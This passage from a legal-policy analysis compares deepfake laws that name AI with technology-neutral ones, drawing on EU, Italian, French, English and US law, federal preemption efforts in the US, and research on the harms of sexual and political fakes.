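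Naming deepfakes in an offence also makes it clearer to people who are not lawyers that the conduct is a crime. A head teacher who learns that a pupil has been making fake nudes of classmates may not recognise them as "purported intimate images", and a police officer may tell the girls' parents that no law applies. Rosen advises legislators to balance broad and narrow language while specifically covering deepfake technology. This is sensible, but the argument rests more on common sense than on evidence that police act differently under differently worded statutes. It also doesn't require an AI-only law, because legislators can name deepfakes in an open list or in the title of a broader offence.

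### Why some scholars distrust neutral laws

Some supporters of AI-specific laws see it as an advantage that these laws can go out of date, because legislators then have to revisit them when the technique changes. Paul Ohm, a law professor, made the fullest version of this argument in his contribution to the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He was writing about surveillance, where US officials had persuaded Congress to replace several technology-specific rules with technology-neutral ones.

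One of Ohm's examples is a federal statute on devices that record whom a person calls. Until 2001 the statute referred to the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. Those words easily covered mobile phones as well as landlines, which raised much the same privacy questions, but they did not cover the internet. The Justice Department had to ask Congress for wider powers, and Congress refused several times before agreeing after the attacks of September 2001. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. An ordinary sunset clause ends a law on a date legislators pick in advance, which may be too early or too late, while a technology sunset ends it when the facts have changed enough to justify a new debate.

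Neutral laws can instead expand to cover conduct that lawmakers never considered. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to design their systems so that police with legal authority could tap them. The hearings and committee reports dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but Congress wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband internet and some internet calls, over the objections of privacy groups, libraries and universities, and a court upheld the decision. Ohm writes that when a neutral law expands like this, it "loses its tether to the evidence Congress considered".

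The same thing could happen with a deepfake law. Suppose a state holds hearings on nudification tools and then adopts RAINN's model text. The legislators would have heard from victims of AI fakes and perhaps from software companies, but probably nothing about life drawing. Yet the text could also cover the pencil drawing of the actress.

Ohm's argument about sunsets is less convincing for deepfakes. A surveillance statute gives power to the state, and when it no longer fits, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches still protects people. Ohm relies on this protection. He accepts that technology-specific laws need neutral rules behind them, and that a lapse would be unacceptable if it left crime untraceable or surveillance unchecked. When a deepfake offence lapses, victims have only patchy general law to protect them while legislators debate the next technique.

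The phrase "artificial intelligence" is also too general to produce a useful sunset. Ohm criticises a 2002 statute that referred to an FBI monitoring tool by its model name, DCS-1000. He suggests describing a technology one or two steps more generally than the product that caused the alarm, such as a "packet-capture device". For deepfakes, that might mean "face-swapping software". "Artificial intelligence" is several steps more general and could stay in a statute for decades without forcing anyone to reconsider the law. Washington's phrase "generative adversarial network techniques" is closer to Ohm's advice, and it would already be out of date without the open-ended words that follow it.

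Legislatures also review laws that don't name AI, usually after a case goes wrong. England replaced its 2015 offence, and the Canadian government proposed amending section 162.1 within months of the first Ontario ruling on fakes.

Bennett Moses raises a different objection, that no wording can make a law future-proof. She imagines a law requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes. A technology-neutral version would require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. But that would unfairly ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Legislators could keep making the rule more general until it required everyone to preserve human life, but a rule that general would be no use to a car manufacturer.

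She also points out that legislators often use a word as shorthand for a broader idea because, at the time, it seems to cover everything they have in mind. They may write "document", for example, when they mean any preserved communication. The word "recording" caused this problem in the Canadian definition of an intimate image.

Bennett Moses does accept neutral wording in some cases. She thinks a law about one technology can be right when the problem is limited, or when legislators with different aims can't agree on a broader law. But to reduce uncertainty, she suggests defining a general term and adding a non-exclusive list of examples, as open-list deepfake laws do. She would also rather judge neutrality across a whole legal system, including its courts, agencies and law reform bodies, than expect it of each statute.

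Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, takes on US copyright law, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out his four objections:

- Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply old rules to new technologies.
- Neutral laws have especially fuzzy edges, and Congress is slow to clear them up because it assumes that a neutral law needs no updating.
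- Judges apply such laws differently depending on whether they look at how a technology works or at what it produces.
- Neutrality can favour established businesses over new ones.

The last of these has little to do with fake nudes, but the others apply to them too. In the Nova Scotia case on nudification tools, for instance, the prosecution emphasised what the software produced, and the defence how it worked. The unclear boundaries matter even more in criminal law than in copyright, because a person who misjudges them can go to prison.

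Greenberg would replace the general right with rights over specified categories of technology and have an agency decide where new inventions belong. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's criticism of the general right but not with this solution. Courts would still have to compare each new technology with the categories, so the proposal would replace one unclear boundary with several. An AI-only deepfake law has the same problem, since a court has to decide both whether the picture is realistic and whether the software counts as AI.

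This scholarship shows that calling a law neutral is no argument in its favour, but it isn't about deepfakes and doesn't show that deepfake laws should be limited to AI. Ohm would replace the presumption for neutrality with a plainer rule: "Treat similar technologies alike and differing technologies differently." Under that rule, whether the law should treat AI fakes and hand-made fakes alike depends on whether they are similar in the ways that matter.

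### The European Union's definition

Article 3(60) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is probably the best-known deepfake definition that names AI. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) breaks it into four conditions.

The content must be "AI-generated or manipulated". Generating means creating something new, for example from a written prompt, while manipulating means altering something that already exists, such as a photograph. The grammar leaves it slightly unclear whether the manipulation must also involve AI. The usual reading is that it must, but this hardly matters in practice because the Act requires labels only from those who use an AI system to make deep fakes, so the man with Photoshop would not have to label his work on either reading.

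The content must also be an image, sound recording or video, so text doesn't count as a deep fake, however well it imitates someone's style.

Next, the content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". A fake photograph of a burning building can therefore be a deep fake with nobody in it, but a photorealistic unicorn cannot, because unicorns don't exist. It is less clear how close the resemblance must be, since a generated face might belong to no one and still look like thousands of people. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, says that the content must "appreciably" resemble something that exists, but commentators disagree about whether the extra word changes anything.

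Finally, the content must "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", so fooling software is not enough. The Act does not specify an average or reasonable person, so a picture that would deceive only a child might qualify. Meding and Sorge consider it unclear whose knowledge and abilities count. They conclude that the definition as a whole leaves too much room for interpretation, partly because no photograph shows reality without some processing.

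The definition does not depend on consent, so a realistic AI double of an actor is a deep fake even if the actor agreed to it. That is reasonable for a labelling rule, which protects viewers, but Meding and Sorge note that others have criticised this focus for neglecting the victims of sexual fakes.

Of the five test cases, only the AI face swap clearly meets the definition, because the composite, the lookalike, the slowed speech and the drawing all lack the AI element. A legislature that copied Article 3(60) into a criminal code would leave out most older methods of faking and would still have to explain who "a person" is. The definition is a poor example of the certainty that supporters of AI-specific laws hope for.

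### Italy's AI-only offence

Italy went further than the EU and made AI an element of a crime. Its AI law, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), took effect on 10 October 2025 and added Article 612-quater to the penal code. Ethica Societas, an Italian journal, translates the name of the offence as "Unlawful dissemination of content generated or altered through artificial intelligence systems". To convict, a court must find that:

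- the accused passed on, published or otherwise spread images, videos or voices without the consent of the person concerned;
- someone had falsified or altered them by using AI systems;
- they were capable of deceiving people about whether they were genuine; and
- spreading them caused that person "unjust harm", meaning harm that the law does not permit.

The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim to proceed, except in some cases, such as when the victim is a child.

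The offence covers voices as well as pictures and isn't limited to sexual material, so it could apply to a fake recording of a candidate. The harm requirement gives harmless jokes some protection. But the deception requirement may let off a man who posts an AI nude of his colleague with the word "fake" stamped across it. If McGlynn was right in her evidence to the Australian court that the harm doesn't come only from deceiving viewers, the offence leaves out some victims who need protection.

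The AI element leaves a larger gap. Suppose the man posts his Photoshop composite without his colleague's consent, people believe it, and she suffers for it. He still hasn't committed the offence in Article 612-quater, because he didn't use AI. The main objection to any AI-only offence is that two equally convincing pictures of the same woman can lead to different legal results because of how someone made them.

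Supporters can reply that other offences cover the composite. In Italy the obvious candidate is Article 612-ter, the intimate image offence of 2019, which carries one to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000. But it applies to sexually explicit images "meant to remain private". The composite combines pictures from the colleague's social media pages with a published nude of someone else, so it is hard to say that anyone meant it to remain private. According to a bill in the lower house of parliament (Camera dei deputati, 2025), the existing tools, including this offence, do not fully reach the production and organised sharing of AI deepfakes. The offence's wording fits hand-made fakes no better than AI ones. The new offence doesn't fully close the gap either, since it punishes spreading a fake but not making one.

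Defamation fits better, because posting the composite would probably damage the woman's reputation. Defamation through a means of publicity carries six months to three years in prison, or a fine. If the man keeps harassing her, he may also be guilty of stalking. So the reply is partly right for Italy, because the man would probably have committed some crime. But he could just be fined for a picture that would be punishable by at least a year in prison if he had used AI. That difference is hard to justify by what the two men did to their victims.

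Italian law already contained a better model. Since 2006, its offence of virtual child pornography has covered images made with graphic processing techniques that make unreal situations look real. Because the offence depends on the result, it needed no amendment to cover image generators.

The 2025 law also names AI in provisions where it affects only the punishment, which leaves no such gap. Article 294 of the penal code sets a prison term of one to five years for using violence, threats or deceit to interfere with a person's political rights. The new law raised this to two to six years if the deceit involves AI. Someone who deceives voters without AI can still be guilty of the basic offence. The law also allows courts to increase the sentence for crimes in general when AI served as an insidious means, made it harder to defend against the crime or made the consequences worse.

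Such provisions fit the reasons for worrying about AI better than Article 612-quater does. Carfagna, Brambilla and colleagues (2025) justify another bill, *Introduzione dell'articolo 171-ter.1 della legge 22 aprile 1941, n. 633*, on the grounds that AI can produce hyper-realistic imitations of a person's appearance, voice and movements. If that makes some fakes more harmful, a court can take it into account when sentencing without excusing equally convincing fakes made by other means.

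### France's older offence

In 1970, France made it an offence to publish a montage made with a person's words or image without their consent. The offence, now Article 226-8 of the penal code, did not apply if the montage was obviously one or if the publisher said so. It covered montages made by any technique, including splicing audio tape, cutting up photographs and using Photoshop.

In May 2024 parliament amended the article as part of a law on digital regulation. Besides montages, it now covers visual or sound content "generated by algorithmic processing" that represents a person's image or words without consent. As with montages, content is exempt if it is obviously generated or labelled as such. The basic penalty is still up to one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, rising to two years and €45,000 if the offender uses an online service.

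Parliament probably added to a law that already looked neutral because of the word "montage", which ordinarily means something put together from existing pieces. A face swap fits that description, but a generator can produce a new picture of a politician, or a sentence in a singer's voice, without pasting in any existing picture or recording. A defence lawyer could argue that this was no montage, and French courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly. The word was the kind of shorthand that Bennett Moses describes. In 1970 it covered every practical way of making a convincing fake, but perhaps it no longer did once generators could make them.

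The French amendment is good evidence for naming new techniques, because it removed the doubt before a case like the Canadian ones could depend on it. But it is poor evidence for an AI-only law, because the French parliament kept the montage offence and added generated content beside it. It also chose "algorithmic processing", which is broader than AI on most definitions and avoids an argument about what counts as intelligent.

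The same French law created a separate offence for sexual fakes, Article 226-8-1, which also covers both montages, such as Photoshop composites, and algorithmically generated content, such as AI face swaps. Labelling the material as fake is no defence to this offence. The maximum penalty for either kind is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 if the material is posted online.

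## The case for using both: general rules for images, AI rules for tools and labels

Legislators can define deepfakes differently in different laws, and on this view the right definition depends on whom the law addresses. They can forbid people to publish convincing fakes made with any tool, and write separate rules for the companies that build image generators.

The argument for using both is that publishers and software companies control different things. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague chooses what the picture shows and who receives it, so a court can judge him on those facts. The company whose software he used may never see the picture, but it chooses what material to train its system on, which requests the system blocks and what hidden data goes into each file. A law about those choices has to specify the kind of software it covers, because simpler tools, such as pencils,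 don't involve them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, comes closest to an official statement of this view. Its recitals set different limits for providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, and for deployers, who use them. They also state that the new bans "do not preclude prosecution" under criminal law, and that people keep their national rights over their image, privacy and dignity. The relevant criminal laws include those required by a 2024 directive on violence against women. Under it, member states must punish people who publish manipulated sexual images of someone without consent, whether or not the images were made with AI.

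Luna Sanz, an expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, welcomed the amendment because it put responsibility "not only on the perpetrators of such abuse, but also on the companies". Legislators elsewhere are moving in the same direction. Abbas and colleagues sort the world's laws on false content into six models and find that new activity since 2023 has concentrated on three: rules for platforms' systems, remedies for victims, and rules on provenance (records of where a file came from). They also warn that enforcement can differ substantially from the written law, so the trend is weak evidence that these rules work.

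The argument is most convincing for duties to build safeguards into software. Some other rules for companies don't need to mention AI. A ban on supplying tools for an abusive purpose, such as the one England now has, can apply however the tool works.

### England's offence of supplying a generator

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, with effect from 29 June 2026. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, English law's term for fakes that look like intimate photographs or films of a real person. It doesn't mention AI, but a "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a website, a chatbot or the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. The maximum penalty is three years in prison,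 compared with six months for creating an image.

A supplier can't avoid the offence just by denying that this is what the tool is for. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant supplied the tool for that use. A reasonable person would think so of a site that promises to undress any woman in a photograph, even if its terms of service described it as entertainment.

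Suppliers have a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the generator to make such images without consent. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people investigating crime, all of whom may need to handle a generator. Internet companies are exempt if they only carry other people's data, or if they unknowingly host a generator and remove it promptly once they know. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

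The offence applies most clearly to a nudification tool. Its supplier would need the defence of reasonable steps, which is hard to prove for a website that accepts any photograph. The definition of a generator contains no reference to consent, so it also covers a service for adult performers who want fake nudes of themselves. That service would have to prove that it checked who was in each picture.

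People can use a general image editor such as Photoshop to fake a nude, but no reasonable person would think that its maker supplied it for that purpose, so the maker commits no offence, with or without safeguards. Someone who sold a pack of nude bodies and advertised it for pasting under classmates' faces probably would commit an offence. Someone who offers to make such composites by hand for a fee also seems to be supplying a "service" of the same kind, and neither of them needs AI to commit the offence.

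General AI models are the difficult case. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose image generator with weak filters, and many customers use it to undress women they know. Grok is a general system that people used in this way. A prosecutor could argue that "all the circumstances" include what the company knew and how little it did to prevent it. The defence could reply that section 66I covers a thing supplied "for use as" a generator, which suggests a purpose, and that failing to remove a capability doesn't make it a purpose. The defence's reading fits the section's wording better. If it succeeds, the company never has to show that it took reasonable steps. The offence is five months old, so the courts have had little time to settle the question.

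People who modify a general model are easier to prosecute. Someone who trains a freely available model further on nude photographs and posts the result as an undressing tool has both adapted the model and supplied it. Operators abroad may be out of reach, however. The section extends to acts outside the country by UK nationals and organisations, but many nudification sites have no obvious connection with Britain.

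Section 66I shows that a law about tools can be technology-neutral if it depends on the tool's purpose. Such a law is less suited to making the owner of a general-purpose system add safeguards, which was the EU's aim.

### The EU's ban on certain AI systems

The European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, published in November 2025, did not ban nudification tools. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and Parliament agreed on a text in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

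The new Article 5(1)(ba) forbids anyone to put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A companion clause deals with child sexual abuse material. Taken alone, the words about intimate images would ban almost any capable image generator, so a further paragraph limits them. A provider breaks the rule in only two situations:

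- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The safeguards in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Providers must keep up with the state of the art and account for users who try to get round the protections. They must also respond to reports of misuse, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. That qualification matters for models that anyone can download, because the provider cannot control copies on other people's computers.

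This fills the gap that the English offence probably leaves for general AI models. A company with weak filters can't defend itself by showing that it built the system for other purposes. The ban is narrower than section 66I in another way, because it covers only AI systems. It doesn't cover the pack of nude bodies, the man who makes composites to order, or an ordinary editor without a feature that generates new parts of a picture. Even an AI tool may change the background or improve the contrast of an existing nude, because the ban applies only to changes that expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity.

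Most of the safeguards in the recitals would make no sense for software that doesn't generate anything, which is a good but incomplete reason to name AI here. Photoshop has for years blocked users from opening scans of many banknotes, so legislators could in principle require conventional software to recognise some kinds of abuse too. But banknotes carry patterns that software can look for, and recognising those is much easier than recognising that a nude is fake and made without the person's consent.

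An AI-only rule for tools also leaves a smaller gap than an AI-only offence of publishing, such as Italy's. The EU's ban doesn't cover people who sell non-AI tools specifically for faking nudes, but there are probably very few of them.

Euronews (2026) reported that the ban also targets users who create intimate fakes of real people. Among users, however, it covers only deployers who use a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so a man who makes a face swap of a former colleague at home is probably outside the ban. If so, the EU relies on general criminal law to deal with him, as supporters of the combined approach would expect.

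AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) supported a ban but asked legislators to define consent precisely, assign liability clearly and spare legitimate uses. Semenzin, another expert in the Tech Policy Press article, wanted the person who makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove refusal. The final text partly does this. According to its recitals, a system intended for making intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. That obligation falls on the company and doesn't change what prosecutors in each member state have to prove against an individual.

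### Marks and disclosure

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes two separate duties. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is artificial. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this duty covers synthetic sound, images, video and text. Deployers who use AI to make a deep fake must tell their audience that the content is artificial.

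Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, but gave deployers no extra time. The Commission is supposed to encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling, and if it finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules itself.

One objection to these duties is that they don't help viewers identify fakes made without AI, such as the clip of the lookalike taking a bribe. Labels could even make such fakes more convincing, because some viewers who get used to seeing them on AI-generated pictures may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

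The other objection is that the duties burden harmless uses. A deep fake under the Act need not show a person, so a hotel that uses AI to generate a picture of its own lobby may have to say so, even if the picture is accurate. The Act does exempt providers from marking the output of tools that merely assist with standard editing. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers only have to disclose the artificial content in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

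These objections are much weaker against marking than against disclosure. Once a company has built a marking system, adding invisible data to another picture costs very little and doesn't interrupt the viewer. The duty also has to apply to particular software, because a company can mark only what passes through its own system, not a composite someone made elsewhere. Incomplete marking is still useful as long as nobody treats it as complete.

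The duty to disclose is different because it falls on the person who shows the picture to others. The campaign worker knows that the candidate never took the envelope of cash, and she could say so in a caption as easily as someone who generated the scene with AI. The combined approach therefore implies that a rule for her should depend on what the clip shows. France's montage offence and Alabama's election law already come close to this, since both accept a notice that doesn't mention AI.

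So Article 50's disclosure duty doesn't fit the argument that supposedly justifies it. The mismatch has a practical explanation, since the AI Act regulates AI systems and a rule about lookalike actors would have been out of place in it. But a legislature writing its own disclosure law has little reason to cover only AI. It could require AI companies to mark their output and anyone who publishes a convincing false depiction of a candidate to say that it is false.

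### Federal override of state AI laws

American states have another reason to consider which of their laws name AI. Congress can override state law on most subjects (preemption), and since 2025 Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. Their proposals have tended to exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that don't single out AI. A state law against AI-made fakes could therefore be preempted while a technology-neutral law against the same pictures stayed in force.

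The House of Representatives' version of a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing regulations on AI and automated decision-making for ten years. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), this version made exceptions for generally applicable laws and for provisions that created criminal liability. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of June 2025 would instead have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, and it dropped the exception for criminal provisions.

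Suppose one state had an AI-only deepfake offence like Italy's and another had a neutral offence like England's. The House text would probably have allowed both. The Senate text would have clearly exempted only the neutral offence, so the state with the AI-only offence would have risked losing its broadband money. That state could have argued that it was regulating people who post pictures and not AI itself, but it could not have been sure the argument would succeed. AI labelling duties and AI-only rights to sue were at risk under either text.

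The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also directed White House officials to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI laws. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, that law would exempt state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure, government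 procurement and "other topics as shall be determined".

These exceptions limit the law that officials were to propose and don't stop the task force from suing. The named topics include children but not likeness or adult victims of intimate fakes. Even so, MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that some states increasingly favour rules for companion chatbots as a safer option because of the child safety exception.

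An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as writing that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and funding.

The White House published its AI recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, they would override many state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, including laws that restrict using AI for things that are lawful without it. An AI-only deepfake offence could be challenged on this ground if the state lets people make the same picture in Photoshop. The objection doesn't apply to an offence that covers realistic depictions however they are made.

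The framework's exception for children also depends on neutral wording. It would let states enforce "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", including bans on child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI", as quoted in *Trump new ai policy framework*, thevergetoday.pages.dev's copy of a report in The Verge. Under that wording, a state that relies on an old, general ban is safer than one that passed a separate ban for AI images.

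Neutral wording may not be enough, however. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds "very little agreement among experts" about what "generally applicable" covers. One of his examples is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but which legislators obviously passed because AI had become good at imitating singers. Bullock expects different courts to reach different conclusions about such laws. The same doubt applies, perhaps more strongly, to an open list that explicitly names AI as an example.

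Congress could also bar states from legislating on a subject that it defines without reference to AI. Some federal child safety and privacy bills would override any state law that "relates to" their subject. FOSI's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026) warns that this standard could displace far more state legislation than one limited to actual conflicts. If a federal likeness law included such a clause, it could override a state likeness law even if the state law didn't single out AI. Such a federal law is plausible because the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised replicas, was part of a preemption package under discussion in 2026, according to Feedbagel's *White House and Congress relaunch push for federal AI preemption package*, an automated news summary.

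More recent proposals threaten deepfake laws much less. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft, would leave California's laws on deepfake pornography in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and reporting incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so even an AI-only deepfake law would be unaffected. It also expressly lets states use criminal and privacy law to regulate people who use AI, and lets them protect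 minors from sexually explicit content.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, and Trahan proposed in November that it leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes broad preemption less likely soon. Preemption therefore still threatens AI-specific deepfake laws, but less than it did in mid-2025.

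Neutral wording would protect only part of the combined approach from preemption. A state that took this approach would have general offences for people who publish fakes, which most preemption proposals would leave in place, and AI rules for companies, which those proposals are most likely to override. The March framework would stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". That restriction could block a state version of the EU's duty to build safeguards. An offence like section 66I would be more likely to survive, because it doesn't single out AI and it punishes suppliers for what they themselves offered.

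## Whether AI makes the harm different

Both sides of the debate appeal to harm, but they often conflate two claims. The first is that an AI fake hurts its victim, or deceives its audience, more than an equally convincing fake made another way. The second is that AI has increased the number of fakes so much that the law needs to respond differently, even if each fake does no more damage than before. A legislature could easily accept the second claim and reject the first.

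If a woman's friends can't tell an AI picture of her from an equally convincing Photoshop composite, they will react to both in the same way unless they learn how each was made. Any difference in harm has to come from what people know or suspect about the method. For example, viewers who know that AI fakes are common may be quicker to doubt a picture, while a victim who knows that a man used a generator may fear that he will make a hundred more.

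### Sexual fakes and the people they show

The public seems to judge sexual deepfakes mainly by what they show. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults about several kinds of deepfake video. Participants rated pornographic ones made without consent as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted to punish their makers as criminals. Labeling these videos as fictional didn't make them seem any less wrong. Participants thought other deepfakes were substantially less wrongful if they were labeled as fictional, or if they didn't show the person doing something disgraceful, such as taking illegal drugs.

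In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

The finding on labels fits Clare McGlynn's evidence in the Australian case that deception isn't the whole harm, and it counts against Italy's deception requirement, at least for sexual images. But Kugler and Pace compared deepfakes with real images, not with hand-made fakes, so the slight extra blame might reflect the use of AI or simply the fact that someone invented the scene.

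Opinion surveys also measure what onlookers think, which can differ from what victims suffer. Eaton et al. (2025) asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia about victims of sexual deepfakes. Participants thought men were harmed less than women, and Black women less than white or Asian women. Those judgements probably reflect the participants' assumptions more than the harm victims experienced.

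Research with victims is harder and much smaller in scale. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators in June 2024. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame, heavy drinking, trouble at work and withdrawal from social life. One woman had stopped using social media. Researchers have documented nearly all of these effects in people whose real intimate pictures were shared.

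The interviewers did find one harm that victims of real images don't face: having to prove the picture is fake. A woman they call Stella dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and asked, "How do I prove that's not me?" The man who made the images had sent them to her and insisted they were of her. Another woman, Taylor, found fake sexual images of herself on a fake OnlyFans page. One of her managers had followed the page and assumed it was her second job.

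This burden comes from fabrication, not from AI, although Flynn and colleagues present it as distinctive of deepfakes. A convincing Photoshop composite would have put Stella and Taylor in the same position. The researchers didn't limit their interviews to cases involving AI. Anyone who had experienced the making, sharing or threatened sharing of a "manipulated sexualized image or video" was eligible. Their findings are therefore evidence for treating fakes separately from real photographs, for example in support services or rules of evidence, but they give little reason to separate AI fakes from others.

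AI may still add to a victim's fear in a way that a single handmade picture doesn't. Several of the women interviewed worried less about the image they had seen than about what else might exist or appear later. One of them, Kim, said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." That fear is more reasonable if the man who made the image can make another in a minute, and removing the first one then does less to relieve it. This difference in harm is plausible, but 15 interviews without a comparison group can't show how large it is.

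*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. It found that 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, and 12.3% said someone had shared a real or apparent nude or sexual image of them without permission. Among those who reported any abuse involving intimate images, 61.4% said their most significant experience had harmed them in at least one way, and a third reported damage to their mental health. The harm figures combine people whose images were real with people whose images were fake, so they don't show which group suffered more.

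Researchers know even less about the harm to children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) concludes that it is not yet clear whether AI-made abuse images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. It also describes offenders using AI to turn existing images of past victims into new or more violent ones, which would be difficult to do by hand. Even if police have catalogued every original picture so that platforms can block it, the new ones won't match the catalogue.

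### Political fakes and what voters believe

The best-known experiment on political deepfakes found that they fooled many people, but no more than simpler lies did (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*). The researchers made their own deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. They ran the study in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

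In one experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the 2020 Democratic primary. Some also saw an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video made people like Warren slightly less, but its effect wasn't significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or an ordinary attack advertisement.

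An earlier pair of experiments suggests why video had so little advantage. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans political messages drawn from 72 real clips. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. People who watched were more likely to believe the event had happened, but the video changed their attitudes and intentions only a little more than the transcript did.

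Both studies are weak evidence about how dangerous deepfakes are today, because the 2020 deepfakes came from much weaker software than campaigns can use now and Wittenberg's clips weren't fakes at all. They still undermine the idea that voters are helpless against one particular technique. Better generators might have widened the gap between video and text, but they could hardly widen the gap between an AI video and an equally convincing video of a lookalike actor, because viewers would see much the same thing.

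AI may do more damage by making people doubt recordings in general. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment using a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some people saw deceptively edited versions, while others saw the full version, which reveals the trick. The deceptive versions didn't convince more people that Obama had said it, but they left many more unsure whether the video was real.

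Politicians can exploit that uncertainty by dismissing genuine recordings as fakes, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports from several studies that public figures can win support this way. The tactic worked better against written reports than against video, at least at that time. Partisanship makes genuine footage easier to dismiss. In the study by Barari and colleagues, only 20% of Democrats believed that real, embarrassing footage of Obama was authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans.

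Regina Rini argues that recordings are a backstop for human testimony, because witnesses are more careful when a recording could contradict them. She argues that deepfakes weaken this backstop. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, replies that recordings were never the only backstop. He regards deepfakes as one of many sources of misinformation, whose success depends on good timing and on getting the attention of a distracted public.

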